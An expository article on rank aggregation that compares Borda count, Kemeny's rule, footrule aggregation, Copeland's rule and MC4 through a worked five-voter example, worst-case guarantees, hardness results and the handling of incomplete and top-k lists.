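# Combining Rankings of Real Preferences: Borda Count, Spearman's Footrule and the Limits of Kendall Correlation

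## Rankings, distances between them, and the rules that combine them

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same items into a single ranking. The oldest case is an election in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a rule combines the ballots into one order. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, trace the mathematics back to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century, and then to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth. Borda wanted to give each candidate points for its position on every ballot and add them up. Condorcet wanted to elect the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, if there is one. These two methods can pick different winners, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election in which there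 are good arguments for either choice.

Rankings can come from sources other than human voters. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, treated search engines as voters and web pages as candidates, to merge the engines' results into one better list. Unlike an ordinary election, this setting has few voters and many candidates. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built 7,582 "elections", largely from sports results, music charts and tables of indicators. In one collection, each Formula 1 race is a voter that orders the drivers by finishing time. In another, each of 53 countries orders the day's most-played songs on Spotify, and in a third, twelve measures of quality of life order 216 cities. *A Survey on Rank Aggregation* (2024) adds gene lists from biology experiments, recommendation systems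 and university league tables. The literature uses the vocabulary of elections for all of these, so a "voter" may be a stage of the Tour de France. The collection of input rankings is called the profile.

### What a ranking can leave out

Real data often departs in several ways from the textbook assumption that every voter orders every item. Suppose there are four items, a, b, c and d.

- A full ranking puts every item in order, with no ties: b, d, a, c.
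- An incomplete list orders only some of the items and carries no information about the rest: a viewer who has seen two of four films puts c above a.
- A top-k list is an incomplete list whose missing items all belong below the listed ones: a search engine shows d and then a as its top two results, so b and c come somewhere lower.
- A bucket order is a ranking with ties, a sequence of groups whose members are level: b, then a and d together, then c.
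- A partial order is any consistent set of preferences that leaves some pairs unrelated: a judge puts a above b and has no view on c or d.

An incomplete list and a top-k list can look identical. If a search engine returns the list "d, a" and never indexed b, b might be the best page of all. If it indexed b but cut off its results after two, b ranks below both. Dwork and colleagues met both situations at once in web search, because each engine covers only part of the web and shows only its first few hundred results.

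Bucket orders also differ from partial orders in that if a is tied with c and c is tied with b, then a must be tied with b. In a partial order, two items can both be unrelated to a third and still be ranked against each other. The judge in the example above prefers a to b but has no view on how either compares with c. Brandenburg and colleagues therefore treat bucket orders as a special case of partial orders, and full rankings as a special case of bucket orders.

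Authors use the phrase "partial ranking" for different things. Brandenburg and colleagues use it for rankings with ties. So does *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings* (2016), which uses "incomplete" for rankings of a subset of the items and treats a top-k list as a ranking with ties, where all the remaining items are tied for last. Dwork and colleagues write "partial lists" for lists with missing items. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) mentions both uses and adopts the one for ties. A theorem about "partial rankings" can therefore be about ties or about missing items, and the two problems behave differently.

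Rankings often leave items out, which affects the data researchers can use. PrefLib, the best-known public library of preference data, held 701 elections when Boehmer and Schaar wrote, but only 165 had ten or more candidates and not too many ties. For their own collection, Boehmer and Schaar deleted voters and candidates until every remaining voter ranked every remaining candidate. The remaining preferences are all genuine, but the daily Spotify elections shrank from an average of about 248 songs to about 21.

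### How far apart two rankings are

Most rules for combining rankings rely, explicitly or implicitly, on a measure of distance between rankings. A profile of five voters is enough to show how the usual measures work and where they differ. Three voters rank the items a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a.

Kendall distance is the number of item pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The two kinds of ballot put a and b in opposite orders, and also a and c, but both put b above c, so the Kendall distance between them is 2. Kendall distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other. Here, the first swap turns a, b, c into b, a, c, and the second turns that into b, c, a. The largest possible distance for n items is n(n−1)/2, or 3 for three items, and it occurs when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

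Kendall correlation, usually written tau, rescales the Kendall distance K to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For n items, tau is 1 − 4K/(n(n−1)). The two kinds of ballot have a tau of 1 − 8/6, or about −0.33.

Spearman's footrule compares positions instead of pairs. It is the sum of the absolute differences between each item's positions in the two rankings. Item a moves two places between the ballots (first to third), while b and c move one place each, so the footrule distance is 4. *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain “Measure Of Disarray”* (2021) reproduces an email in which the statistician Persi Diaconis explains that Spearman was a psychologist who used the measure around 1910.

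For three items, the largest possible footrule distance is 4. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, give the maximum as n²/2 for an even number of items and (n² − 1)/2 for an odd number. The ranking b, c, a and the full reversal c, b, a are therefore both at footrule distance 4 from a, b, c, but their Kendall distances from it are 2 and 3. For full rankings, the footrule distance is still always at least the Kendall distance and at most twice as large.

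The squared-difference distance, or Spearman rho distance, also compares positions, but it squares each difference before adding. The distance between the two ballots is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and for a reversal it would be 8. Because of the squaring, one long move adds more than several short ones of the same total length. Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, the one most statistics courses teach, is based on this distance.

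Authors differ on whether to take the square root of this last sum. Aubin, Rolland and colleagues (2026), in *Deepest voting on rankings*, take it, which makes the measure the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of positions. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) rescales the sum of squares without taking the root. The choice matters more when adding distances over a whole profile than when comparing two rankings, because the ranking that minimizes the sum of roots can differ from the one that minimizes the sum of squares, as it does in the five-voter example. Everything that follows uses the sum of squares.

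### Five rules and one profile

Borda count orders the items by their average position in the profile. Equivalently, an item earns one point for every item below it on each ballot, and the items are ranked by total points. In the five-voter profile, a gets two points from each of three voters and nothing from the other two, for a total of 6. Item b gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and c gets 2. The Borda ranking is therefore b, a, c, with average positions of 1.6, 1.8 and 2.6. According to *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015), Borda proposed the method in 1781 as the "method of marks", and the statistician Maurice Kendall arrived at an equivalent rule in the twentieth century by treating the problem as one of estimation.

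A Kemeny ranking is a ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the profile. The ranking a, b, c is at distance 0 from three voters and 2 from the other two, so its total is 4. The ranking b, a, c is at distance 1 from every voter, for a total of 5. The other four orders each total at least 6, so Kemeny's rule gives a, b, c. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, describe the rule as majoritarian because whenever more than half of the input rankings are identical, it outputs that ranking. Here three of the five ballots are identical, so the other two do not affect the result.

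Lederer and colleagues regard this as undesirable in many settings. They return to a second rule that John Kemeny proposed in the same 1959 paper, which squares each voter's Kendall distance before adding. On the five-voter profile the squares sum to 8 for a, b, c and 5 for b, a, c, so the squared version agrees with Borda. Kemeny called the unsquared version the median rule and the squared version the mean rule. "Kemeny's rule" without qualification now means the median rule.

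A second complication is that papers scale the distance differently. Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell published a set of axioms in 1962 and proved that only one distance satisfies them all. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) recounts that the axioms require the smallest positive distance to equal 1. Their distance also covers rankings with ties, where the smallest step is from a tie to a preference, so a complete reversal of a pair has distance 2. For full rankings, the "Kemeny distance" in that literature is therefore exactly double the Kendall distance, and the totals in the example would be 8 and 10. The winning ranking is the same under either convention, but raw numbers from papers using different conventions are not directly comparable.

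Footrule aggregation chooses the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the profile. Its main advantage is that each item adds an amount to the total that depends only on its own position. Finding the best ranking therefore means assigning items to positions so that the total is smallest, a standard problem with fast algorithms. Here, putting a first adds 4, since two voters rank it two places lower. Putting b second adds 2 and putting c third adds 2, so the total for a, b, c is 8. For b, a, c the amounts are 3, 5 and 2, a total of 10. Footrule aggregation gives a, b, c. For incomplete lists, Dwork and colleagues use a scaled version that divides each position by the length of its list.

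The optimal footrule ranking can sometimes be found without computing the costs. Dwork and colleagues observe that if the items' median positions form a proper ranking, with no two alike, then that ranking is optimal for the footrule. The median positions of a, b and c over the five voters are 1, 2 and 3, so the ranking a, b, c is optimal. Borda count differs from the footrule here because it uses average positions instead of medians. The two voters who put a last worsen its average position but cannot change its median.

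Copeland's rule orders items by how many rivals they beat in pairwise majority votes. Item a beats both b and c by three votes to two, and b beats c unanimously, so the order is a, b, c. Definitions differ on tied votes. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026) counts only strict majorities, whereas *Rank Aggregation* (2015) credits an item with every rival it outranks in at least half of the rankings, so both items win a tie. *A Survey on Rank Aggregation* subtracts losses from wins. These differences don't affect the order with five full rankings, because an odd number of voters cannot split evenly, but they can change results when the number of voters is even or some rankings omit items.

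MC4 is the fourth of four rules that Dwork and colleagues built on Markov chains, which are random walks whose next step depends only on the current position. At each step, the walk draws another item at random and moves to it if a majority of the lists that rank both items put it above the current one. Otherwise the walk stays put. MC4 then orders the items by the long-run share of time the walk spends on each. Like Copeland's rule, MC4 uses only the results of majority contests, but its ranking also depends on which rivals an item beats.

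On the five-voter profile, the MC4 walk can move from c to a or b, and from b to a, but it can't leave a, because no item beats a. It eventually reaches a and stays there. The long-run shares are 1 for a and 0 for the other two, which puts a first but leaves b and c tied. *Nonuniform Vote Aggregation Algorithms* (2012) describes such absorbing states as a drawback of Markov chain methods. Dwork and colleagues address this by ranking the items with nonzero long-run shares on top, removing them, and running the walk again on the rest. Without a, the walk ends at b, so MC4 ranks the items a, b, c.

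With only three items there are six possible outcomes, so it is easy to score them all.

| Combined ranking | Total Kendall distance | Total footrule | Total squared difference | Average Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.47 |
| b, a, c | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |
| b, c, a | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0.20 |
| a, c, b | 9 | 14 | 22 | −0.20 |
| c, a, b | 10 | 20 | 30 | −0.33 |
| c, b, a | 11 | 16 | 28 | −0.47 |

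The Borda ranking b, a, c does worse on Kendall distance and on the footrule but better on squared difference. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* states that Borda count always minimises the total squared difference, just as Kemeny's rule always minimises the total Kendall distance.

The last column can be calculated from the first column of numbers. For m voters and n items, the average Kendall correlation is 1 − 4T/(m·n(n−1)), where T is the total Kendall distance. A Kemeny ranking has the smallest possible T, so no ranking has a higher average correlation with the inputs. When Borda count gets 0.33 and Kemeny's rule gets 0.47, the gap measures how far Borda count falls short of the highest possible average correlation, which it isn't designed to maximize.

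Both a and b have a case for first place in the example, so the four rules that differ from Borda count don't show that it is wrong. No voter puts b last, while two voters in five put a last. But a majority prefers a to each of its rivals, which was Condorcet's test. Boutilier (2011), in *CSC2534 Lecture11*, gives a sharper version of the same conflict with seven voters. Item A wins each of its contests by four votes to three, but Borda count puts B first, and so does any other scheme that gives strictly more points for a higher place.

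The rules also don't always divide into the same two groups. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* has an example with five people to rank, in which Copeland's rule gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, Borda count gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and Kemeny's rule gives 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. All three rules put the same people in the top two and differ only in the order of people ranked next to each other. On larger profiles, much of the disagreement between sensible rules may be of this kind, though how much would have to be measured on data.

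### What could count as evidence for a rule

The five ballots alone don't settle the choice between a and b, so a rule needs some other justification. Mathematicians can prove what a rule guarantees on every possible profile, such as how far the footrule's choice can be from a Kemeny ranking. These proofs cover the worst case, which may be very different from the profiles people actually collect.

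Experimenters can instead run the rules on real profiles and score each output by its agreement with the input rankings. This method needs only the rankings, but it inherits any bias in the chosen distance. Dwork and colleagues interpreted their experiments largely in this way, writing that "why these measures are good is moot" and referring readers to textbooks.

Researchers can also compare the output with an answer that does not come from the inputs, such as human judgements of which web pages are relevant to a query. This is the most direct test but the hardest to arrange. Fagin and colleagues point out that there is often no clear notion of "ground truth" on the web, and it is doubtful whether an election has one.

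## What theorems guarantee about Borda, footrule and Kemeny rankings

A proof about a voting rule covers every possible profile, so it needs no data. Most proofs about Borda count and the footrule compare a rule's output with a Kemeny ranking, which makes Kendall distance the standard. A rule with a weak guarantee by that standard may still do well by another. These results hold for full rankings, and several fail when ballots leave items out.

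### How far the footrule can drift from Kendall distance

In 1977 Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved the bounds that link the two distances for full rankings. With K for the Kendall distance and F for the footrule distance, they are

K ≤ F ≤ 2K.

Swapping two neighbouring items gives K = 1 and F = 2, since one pair changes order and two items each move one place. No reordering gives a larger ratio F/K. Reversing a list of ten items changes the order of all 45 pairs and moves the items a total of 50 places, so the ratio is about 1.1. Reversing an even number n of items gives a ratio of n/(n − 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

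The footrule distance F is at most 2K because it takes K swaps of neighbours to turn one ranking into the other, and each swap moves two items by one place, adding at most 2 to F. According to Hadjicostas and Monico's *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group*, F equals 2K exactly when no three items appear in completely reversed order. The two kinds of ballot in the five-voter example, a, b, c and b, c, a, meet this condition, with K = 2 and F = 4.

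The lower limit takes more work to prove, but a hint in *Notes on the combinatorial fundamentals of algebra* (2020) leads to a short proof. Suppose x is above y in one ranking and below it in the other. If x has dropped to y's old position or further, assign the pair to x. Otherwise x's new position lies between y's new and old positions, so assign the pair to y. An item that drops d places is assigned at most d pairs, and an item that rises d places is assigned fewer than d. The number of reversed pairs therefore can't exceed the total displacement.

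Diaconis and Graham proved a stronger lower bound on F, K + T ≤ F, where T is the fewest swaps that turn one ranking into the other when any two items can be swapped. Reversing ten items takes five swaps, so K + T = 45 + 5 = 50, which equals F. Archer, Geary and Laudone (2024), in *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations*, show that K + T = F for a complete reversal of any length.

The simpler inequality is enough to connect the two aggregation rules. Let s be the footrule-optimal ranking and k a Kemeny ranking, and let K and F now stand for totals over the whole profile. Then

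K(s) ≤ F(s) ≤ F(k) ≤ 2K(k).

The middle step holds because no ranking has a smaller footrule total than s. Dwork and colleagues used this argument to justify substituting the footrule for Kemeny's rule, because the footrule ranking's total Kendall distance is never more than twice the smallest possible.

The footrule's worst-case guarantee is modest, since a rule that discards every ballot but one can match it. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, point out that returning the best input ballot has the same factor of 2. The distance between two ballots is at most the sum of their distances from the Kemeny ranking, so the ballots' total distances average at most twice the Kemeny total, and the best ballot can't be worse than that average. Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation*, show that a ballot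 picked at random also has an expected factor of 2 for the footrule total.

### Computing the footrule ranking

The algorithm for footrule aggregation first builds a table of how much each item would add to the footrule total in each position. The table for the five-voter example is as follows.

| Item | Cost in 1st place | Cost in 2nd place | Cost in 3rd place |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 5 | 6 |
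| b | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| c | 8 | 3 | 2 |

A combined ranking uses exactly one cell from each row and each column, and its footrule total is the sum of those cells. With 100 items there are 100! possible rankings but only 10,000 cells. Finding the ranking with the smallest total is a minimum-cost perfect matching problem, in which each item is paired with one position.

One standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, uses the fact that subtracting the same number from every cell in a row lowers every ranking's total equally, so the best ranking stays the same. Subtracting each row's smallest cost here leaves 0, 1, 2 for a; 1, 0, 5 for b; and 6, 1, 0 for c. The three zeros lie in different columns, and no total can be below zero, so a, b, c is optimal. Its cost is the total amount subtracted, 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. When the zeros share columns, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until every item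 can be assigned a zero in a separate position.

This also explains why median positions sometimes give an optimal ranking without any matching. Placing an item at the median of the positions voters gave it minimizes its total distance from those positions, because each move of one place toward the median brings the item closer to at least half the voters' positions, so the total can't rise. If the medians are all different and fill the places from first to last, every item can go at its median, and no ranking can have a smaller total.

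When several items have the same median position, only one can be placed there, and all rankings may tie on the footrule. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b. Every item is ranked first, second and third once, so every median is 2. Each item adds 2 to the footrule total if placed second and 3 if placed first or third, so all six possible rankings have a total of 8. Kendall distance still separates them, with a total of 4 for each of the three ballots and 5 for each of the other three rankings.

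Dwork and colleagues give a matching time of about n^2.5 steps for n items. In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila (2011) used the Hungarian algorithm, which takes about n³ steps, and found it one of the slowest approximate methods they tested. Although the running time is polynomial, rerunning the matching for every new ballot becomes slow, so Alimi and colleagues designed an approximate method that adds each new ballot in about n log n steps.

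### What Borda count optimises and what it can miss

Borda count has a similar optimality proof for a distance that sums squared displacements instead of absolute ones. Putting an item at position p adds m(p − q)² plus a constant to the total distance, where m is the number of voters and q is the item's average position. The constant measures how much the voters disagree about the item and is the same for every ranking. Sorting the items by average position minimizes the sum of the m(p − q)² terms, and therefore the total distance.

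In the five-voter example, the positions in the ranking b, a, c differ from the average positions by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and five times the sum of their squares is 2.8. For the ranking a, b, c, the differences are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives 4.8. These results differ by 2, as do the two rankings' total squared differences from the voters' rankings, 10 and 12.

Borda count's reliance on averages also explains why it can fail to rank an item first even when that item beats every rival. An item's Borda score is the total number of votes it wins in its pairwise contests, so the size of each win counts. In the five-voter example, b's unanimous win over c more than makes up for its narrow loss to a.

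The effect gets stronger as the list grows. Suppose 100 voters rank twelve items. Ninety rank a first, b second and so on, and the other ten use the same order but move a to the bottom. The average position is 2.1 for a and 1.9 for b, so Borda count puts b first, even though 90% of voters rank a above everything else. People who think a should win will see this as a serious fault, and it also gives a minority a reason to put a strong rival last on purpose. Supporters of Borda count can reply that ten voters consider a the worst of twelve options and a good summary should reflect that. But a ballot does not record how much worse the last item is than the others, only how many items are on the list.

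An item that beats every rival may not come first under Borda count, but it can never come last. It wins more than half the votes in each of its contests, so its score is above average.

Coppersmith and colleagues proved more generally that the Borda ranking's total Kendall distance is at most five times the Kemeny ranking's. Their proof relates the two rankings through average positions.

1. Let B be the Kemeny ranking's average Kendall distance from the voters. The gaps between each item's position in the Kemeny ranking and its average position add up to at most 2B, because an item can only be out of place by as much as voters disagree with its pairwise comparisons, and each pair involves two items.
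2. The Borda ranking is at least as close to the average positions as any other ranking, so its gaps also add up to at most 2B.
3. The footrule distance between the Kemeny and Borda rankings is therefore at most 4B. By the Diaconis-Graham inequality, so is the Kendall distance.
4. Moving from one ranking to another can't raise the average distance from the voters by more than the Kendall distance between the two. The Borda ranking's average is therefore at most B + 4B = 5B.

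In the five-voter example, B is 0.8, so the theorem's upper bound on Borda count's average distance is 4. The actual average is 1. In the twelve-item example, the Kemeny ranking has a total distance of 110 and the Borda ranking has 190, about 1.7 times as much.

Coppersmith and colleagues also constructed tournaments where the ratio comes as close to 5 as one likes. A tournament records only a winner for each pair of items, with no vote count. Ballots would give such all-or-nothing results only if they were unanimous on every pair, in which case they would all be identical and there would be nothing to aggregate. These examples therefore don't show that Borda count can be five times worse than Kemeny's rule on real ballots.

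### Why Kemeny rankings are hard to compute

A pair of items adds the size of its minority to a ranking's Kemeny total if the ranking follows the majority's order on that pair. If the ranking reverses that order, the pair adds the majority's margin as well. In the five-voter example, the minorities add up to 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, which is the total for a, b, c. The ranking b, a, c reverses the 3–2 majority for a over b, so its total is 5.

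If the majority preferences are all consistent with a single ranking, that ranking is a Kemeny ranking. The difficulty comes from cycles, such as the three voters whose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities, and in a large profile the cycles overlap, so contradicting one majority may break several cycles at once. Finding the set of majorities with the smallest total margin that breaks every cycle is the feedback arc set problem. It is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

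Dwork and colleagues showed that finding a Kemeny ranking is hard even with four voters. Hardness for an unlimited number of voters is not surprising, because a large electorate can produce almost any pattern of majorities. Their construction starts from an arbitrary graph of arrows and adds a midpoint to each arrow. Two ballots place every original point above the midpoints of its outgoing arrows and arrange everything else in opposite orders. The other two place every original point below the midpoints of its incoming arrows and also reverse the rest. The opposite orders cancel out, and the remaining majorities reproduce the arrows. A fast method for four ballots would therefore solve the feedback arc set problem on any graph.

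With an odd number of voters no pair can be tied, so every two items must have an arrow between them, and the cancelling trick no longer works. The case of three voters stayed open for 25 years, until *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled it. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra produced the proof's central construction, and the proof checker Lean has verified a formal version. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proved the same result independently. Kemeny's rule is now known to be NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three up. For two voters it is trivial, because either ballot is a Kemeny ranking.

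Madarasi also found how strongly voters must agree for the problem to become easy. If more than two-thirds of voters support the majority's choice on every pair, the majorities can't form a cycle. When more than two-thirds prefer a to b and more than two-thirds prefer b to c, more than a third must prefer a to c, which leaves too few voters for a majority of more than two-thirds to prefer c to a. Sorting by majority preference then gives the only Kemeny ranking. At exactly two-thirds, the problem is NP-hard.

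### Repairing a ranking locally

Dwork and colleagues proposed local Kemenization, a repair that takes little computation and works on rankings from any method. It goes through the initial ranking from the top, adding each item to the bottom of a new list and moving it up for as long as a majority prefers it to the item directly above.

In the five-voter example, the Borda ranking is b, a, c, so b enters first. Item a enters below b and moves above it, because three of the five voters prefer a to b. Item c enters last and stays last. The result is a, b, c, which is the Kemeny ranking.

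The repair never increases the total Kendall distance, and afterwards no swap of neighbouring items would reduce it. The repaired ranking also satisfies an extended version of Condorcet's test. If the items split into two groups such that a majority prefers every member of one group to every member of the other, the preferred group is ranked above the other. Dwork and colleagues valued this as a defence against spam, because a page that has fooled only a minority of search engines ends up below the pages that the majority rank above it.

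The repair does not always reach a Kemeny ranking, because it only compares neighbours. Suppose one voter ranks x, z, y, ten rank y, x, z and ten rank z, y, x. The repair leaves the ranking x, z, y unchanged, since majorities of 11 to 10 prefer x to z and z to y. Yet 20 of the 21 voters prefer y to x, and the ranking's total Kendall distance is 40, against 22 for the best ranking. Starting from the Borda ranking y, z, x, which has a total of 23, the repair produces z, y, x, which is a Kemeny ranking.

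### Ballots as noisy measurements

A different kind of theorem assumes that there is a correct ranking and that each ballot is a noisy copy of it. In the Mallows model, the probability of a ballot r is

P(r) = e^(−θK(r, c)) / Z,

where c is the correct, or central, ranking, θ sets how closely voters follow it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At θ = 0 every ballot is equally likely. As θ grows, ballots cluster more tightly around the centre.

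The Mallows model can be pictured as a voter who judges each pair of items separately, with the same chance of error on every pair, and starts again if the judgements form a cycle. If that chance is one in three, then e^(−θ) = 1/2, so each additional pair reversed from the true ranking halves a ballot's probability.

If the voters are independent, the probability of a whole profile is the product of the individual probabilities. The exponents add, and Z does not depend on the centre, so the profile is most probable when the total Kendall distance from the centre to the ballots is smallest. A Kemeny ranking is therefore a maximum-likelihood estimate of the correct ranking for any positive θ. With e^(−θ) = 1/2, the five ballots in the running example are twice as probable if the correct ranking is a, b, c as if it is b, a, c. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, the ballots raise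 the probability of a, b, c to about 55% and that of b, a, c to about 28%.

Borda count also recovers the centre of a Mallows model, given enough votes. If the central ranking places item x above item y, each ballot with x above y can be paired with the ballot that swaps them. Swapping them always increases the Kendall distance from the centre, so the ballot with x above y is more probable. Item x therefore has a better expected position than y, and with enough ballots their observed average positions fall in the right order.

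With three items and e^(−θ) = 1/2, the expected positions are about 1.57, 2 and 2.43, close enough for a sample of five ballots to put the averages in the wrong order. If the model is right, Kemeny's rule makes better use of few votes. With many votes the difference in accuracy disappears, but Kemeny's rule still takes more computation. Madarasi shows that the maximum-likelihood problem in the Mallows model is also NP-hard with three ballots.

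The statistical argument for Kemeny's rule depends on evidence that voters err pair by pair, as the model assumes. If the probability of a ballot instead falls with its footrule distance from the central ranking, the same algebra makes footrule aggregation the maximum-likelihood rule. If it falls with the sum of squared rank differences, the maximum-likelihood rule is Borda count. The argument also assumes that there is a single correct ranking for all voters, which is not true of an electorate divided into two camps.

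### Worst cases and ordinary data

The known guarantees for the main rules, as multiples of the Kemeny total, are these.

| Rule | Largest possible total Kendall distance |
|---|---|
| Best single ballot | 2 times the Kemeny total |
| Footrule aggregation | 2 times |
| Borda count | 5 times |
| Copeland's rule | 4 times in an unpublished proof, 11 times in *Rank Aggregation* |
| MC4 | No fixed multiple; it can grow in proportion to the number of items |

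Each number is an upper limit, and a weaker limit may only mean that nobody has found a better proof, so these numbers can't be used to rank the methods.

The limits are also too loose to be useful on many profiles. If a Kemeny ranking has an average Kendall correlation of t with the ballots, a rule with a factor of f is guaranteed an average correlation of only 1 − f(1 − t). For Borda count, whose factor is 5, this is zero even at t = 0.8, which is strong agreement, and a ranking chosen at random also averages zero. The footrule's guarantee falls to zero at t = 0.5. In the five-voter example, t is 0.47 and Borda count's guarantee is −1.67, which rules nothing out because correlations can't go below −1.

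MC4, the random-walk rule, shows how worst cases can differ from ordinary ones. *Rank Aggregation* contains a profile with n items and 2n + 1 voters on which it fails badly. Half of the 2n main voters rank the items in order from 1 to n, and the other half do the same but move item 1 to the end. The remaining voter moves the last quarter of the list to the front. Without that voter, item 1 would tie with every other item. That voter's ballot makes item 1 lose to everything in the last quarter, so the random walk can jump from item 1 straight to that quarter. As a result, MC4 ranks the last quarter above the quarter before it, although 2n of the 2n + 1 voters prefer the opposite.

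Such a profile is unlikely to arise by accident in collected data. MC4 beat Borda count and the footrule on Kendall distance in the web-search tests of Dwork and colleagues. Alimi and colleagues found that their fast footrule method came very close to the optimum, far closer than its guarantee requires.

Ali and Meila argue that the difficulty of a profile depends mostly on how much the voters agree, which a single worst-case factor does not reflect. They divide problems into strong consensus, weak consensus and no consensus. When the voters agree strongly, an exact search for the Kemeny ranking may need to examine only about n² partial rankings instead of all n! possible orders. If many voters rank at random, every pair splits nearly evenly, so all rankings have nearly the same total and even an arbitrary ranking has an approximation ratio close to 1.

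## How incomplete and tied rankings change the footrule problem

The fast algorithm for footrule aggregation works because each item's contribution to the total distance depends only on its place in the combined ranking. This requires every voter to give every item a position. Search engines, film-goers and survey respondents often leave items out or tie them, and whoever combines their rankings must then decide what position, if any, a missing or tied item has. Some decisions keep the problem easy and others make it as hard as computing Kemeny's rule. For partial orders, even the distance between two rankings can be hard to compute.

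### Why missing items break the matching

The most cautious way to treat an incomplete list is to use only the items on it. Dwork and colleagues do this by projection, removing from the combined ranking every item that the list omits. The footrule distance between this projection and the list is the induced footrule distance. If the combined ranking is d, a, c, b and a viewer's list is c, a, the projection is a, c. Both items are one place off, so the induced distance is 2.

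Under projection, an item's displacement depends on where the other items are placed. For example, suppose a ranking of ten items puts a fifth, and we compare it with the list "a, b". If b is sixth, a comes first in the projection and its displacement is 0. If b is fourth, a comes second and its displacement is 1. So there is no single number for "a in fifth place", which the matching algorithm needs.

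When lists can be incomplete, no algorithm can find the best footrule ranking quickly on every input unless P = NP. Two-item lists are enough to show this. A two-item list costs 0 if the combined ranking keeps its order and 2 if the ranking reverses it. We can draw each list as an arrow from the preferred item to the other one. Deleting the arrows that a combined ranking contradicts leaves a diagram without cycles, and the footrule total is twice the number of deleted arrows. Finding the best ranking therefore means finding the fewest arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. This is the feedback arc set problem, which also makes Kemeny's rule hard. Two-item lists can produce any diagram of arrows, so the footrule problem is as hard as the general feedback arc set problem.

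Every ranking contradicts at least one of the lists "a, b", "b, c" and "c, a", so the smallest total footrule distance is 2. On two-item lists, the induced footrule distance is twice the Kendall distance, so footrule aggregation chooses the same rankings as Kemeny's rule and loses its speed advantage.

### Scaled footrule aggregation

Dwork and colleagues restore the matching by comparing relative positions. In scaled footrule aggregation (SFO), the cost of putting item c in place p is

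W(c, p) = Σ | t(c)/|t| − p/n |,

where the sum runs over the lists t that contain c, t(c) is c's position in the list, |t| is the list's length and n is the number of items in the combined ranking. The third item on a list of six has a scaled position of 0.5, and so does the fifth of ten places in the combined ranking. The cost of c no longer depends on where any other item goes, so the matching algorithm works as before.

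However, this scaling distorts short lists. If a search engine returns its top two of ten items, their scaled positions are 1/2 and 2/2 = 1, the same as those of the fifth and tenth items in a full ranking. The formula therefore pulls the engine's first result towards fifth place and its second towards tenth, whereas a full ranking of ten pulls its second item towards second place.

Some stretching is reasonable if the list is a random sample of the items. The r-th of k sampled items has an expected position of r(n + 1)/(k + 1) in the full ranking of n items. If a viewer has seen two films out of ten, chosen at random, the better one has an expected position of about 3.7 and the other about 7.3. SFO's positions of 5 and 10 are too high even then. If the two films are instead the top of the viewer's full ranking, the right positions are 1 and 2.

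The distortion can produce a ranking that contradicts the only direct evidence about a pair. Suppose three voters rank q, r, s, t and a fourth ranks p, q. The ranking p, q, r, s, t agrees with all four voters and has a scaled footrule total of 1.8. The ranking q, p, r, s, t has a total of 1.5, the smallest possible, although the only voter who compared p with q preferred p. This happens because scaling places q a quarter of the way down each of the three longer lists but p halfway down the short one.

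SFO minimises a different quantity from the induced footrule, so it also loses the footrule ranking's guarantee of a total Kendall distance at most twice the Kemeny total. Dwork and colleagues claim only that the method is reasonably close in spirit to the version for full lists. The experiments on web search results show how well it performs in practice.

### Lists that stop early

A top-k list gives more information than an incomplete list of the same length, because every unlisted item ranks below every listed one. Fagin and colleagues use this by giving all the unlisted items one fixed position, called the location parameter. Their experiments use k + 1, the first place after the end of the list. Putting an unlisted item in place p then adds |p − (k + 1)| to the footrule distance, wherever the other items go. Each item's contribution therefore depends only on its own place, so the matching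 algorithm finds the best ranking.

Placing every unlisted item at position k + 1 ranks all but one of them too high, since only one can actually be there. With a top-2 list and ten items, the eight unlisted ones occupy places 3 to 10, and their average place is 6.5. Fagin and colleagues justified using the average when comparing two top-k lists. Both lists can be extended in many ways to full rankings of all the items that appear on either, and the footrule distance is the same for every extension. It equals the distance obtained by putting the missing items at the average of the free places. For the lists "1, 2" and "3, 4", the free places are 3 and 4, the average is 3.5, and the distance is 2.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 8.

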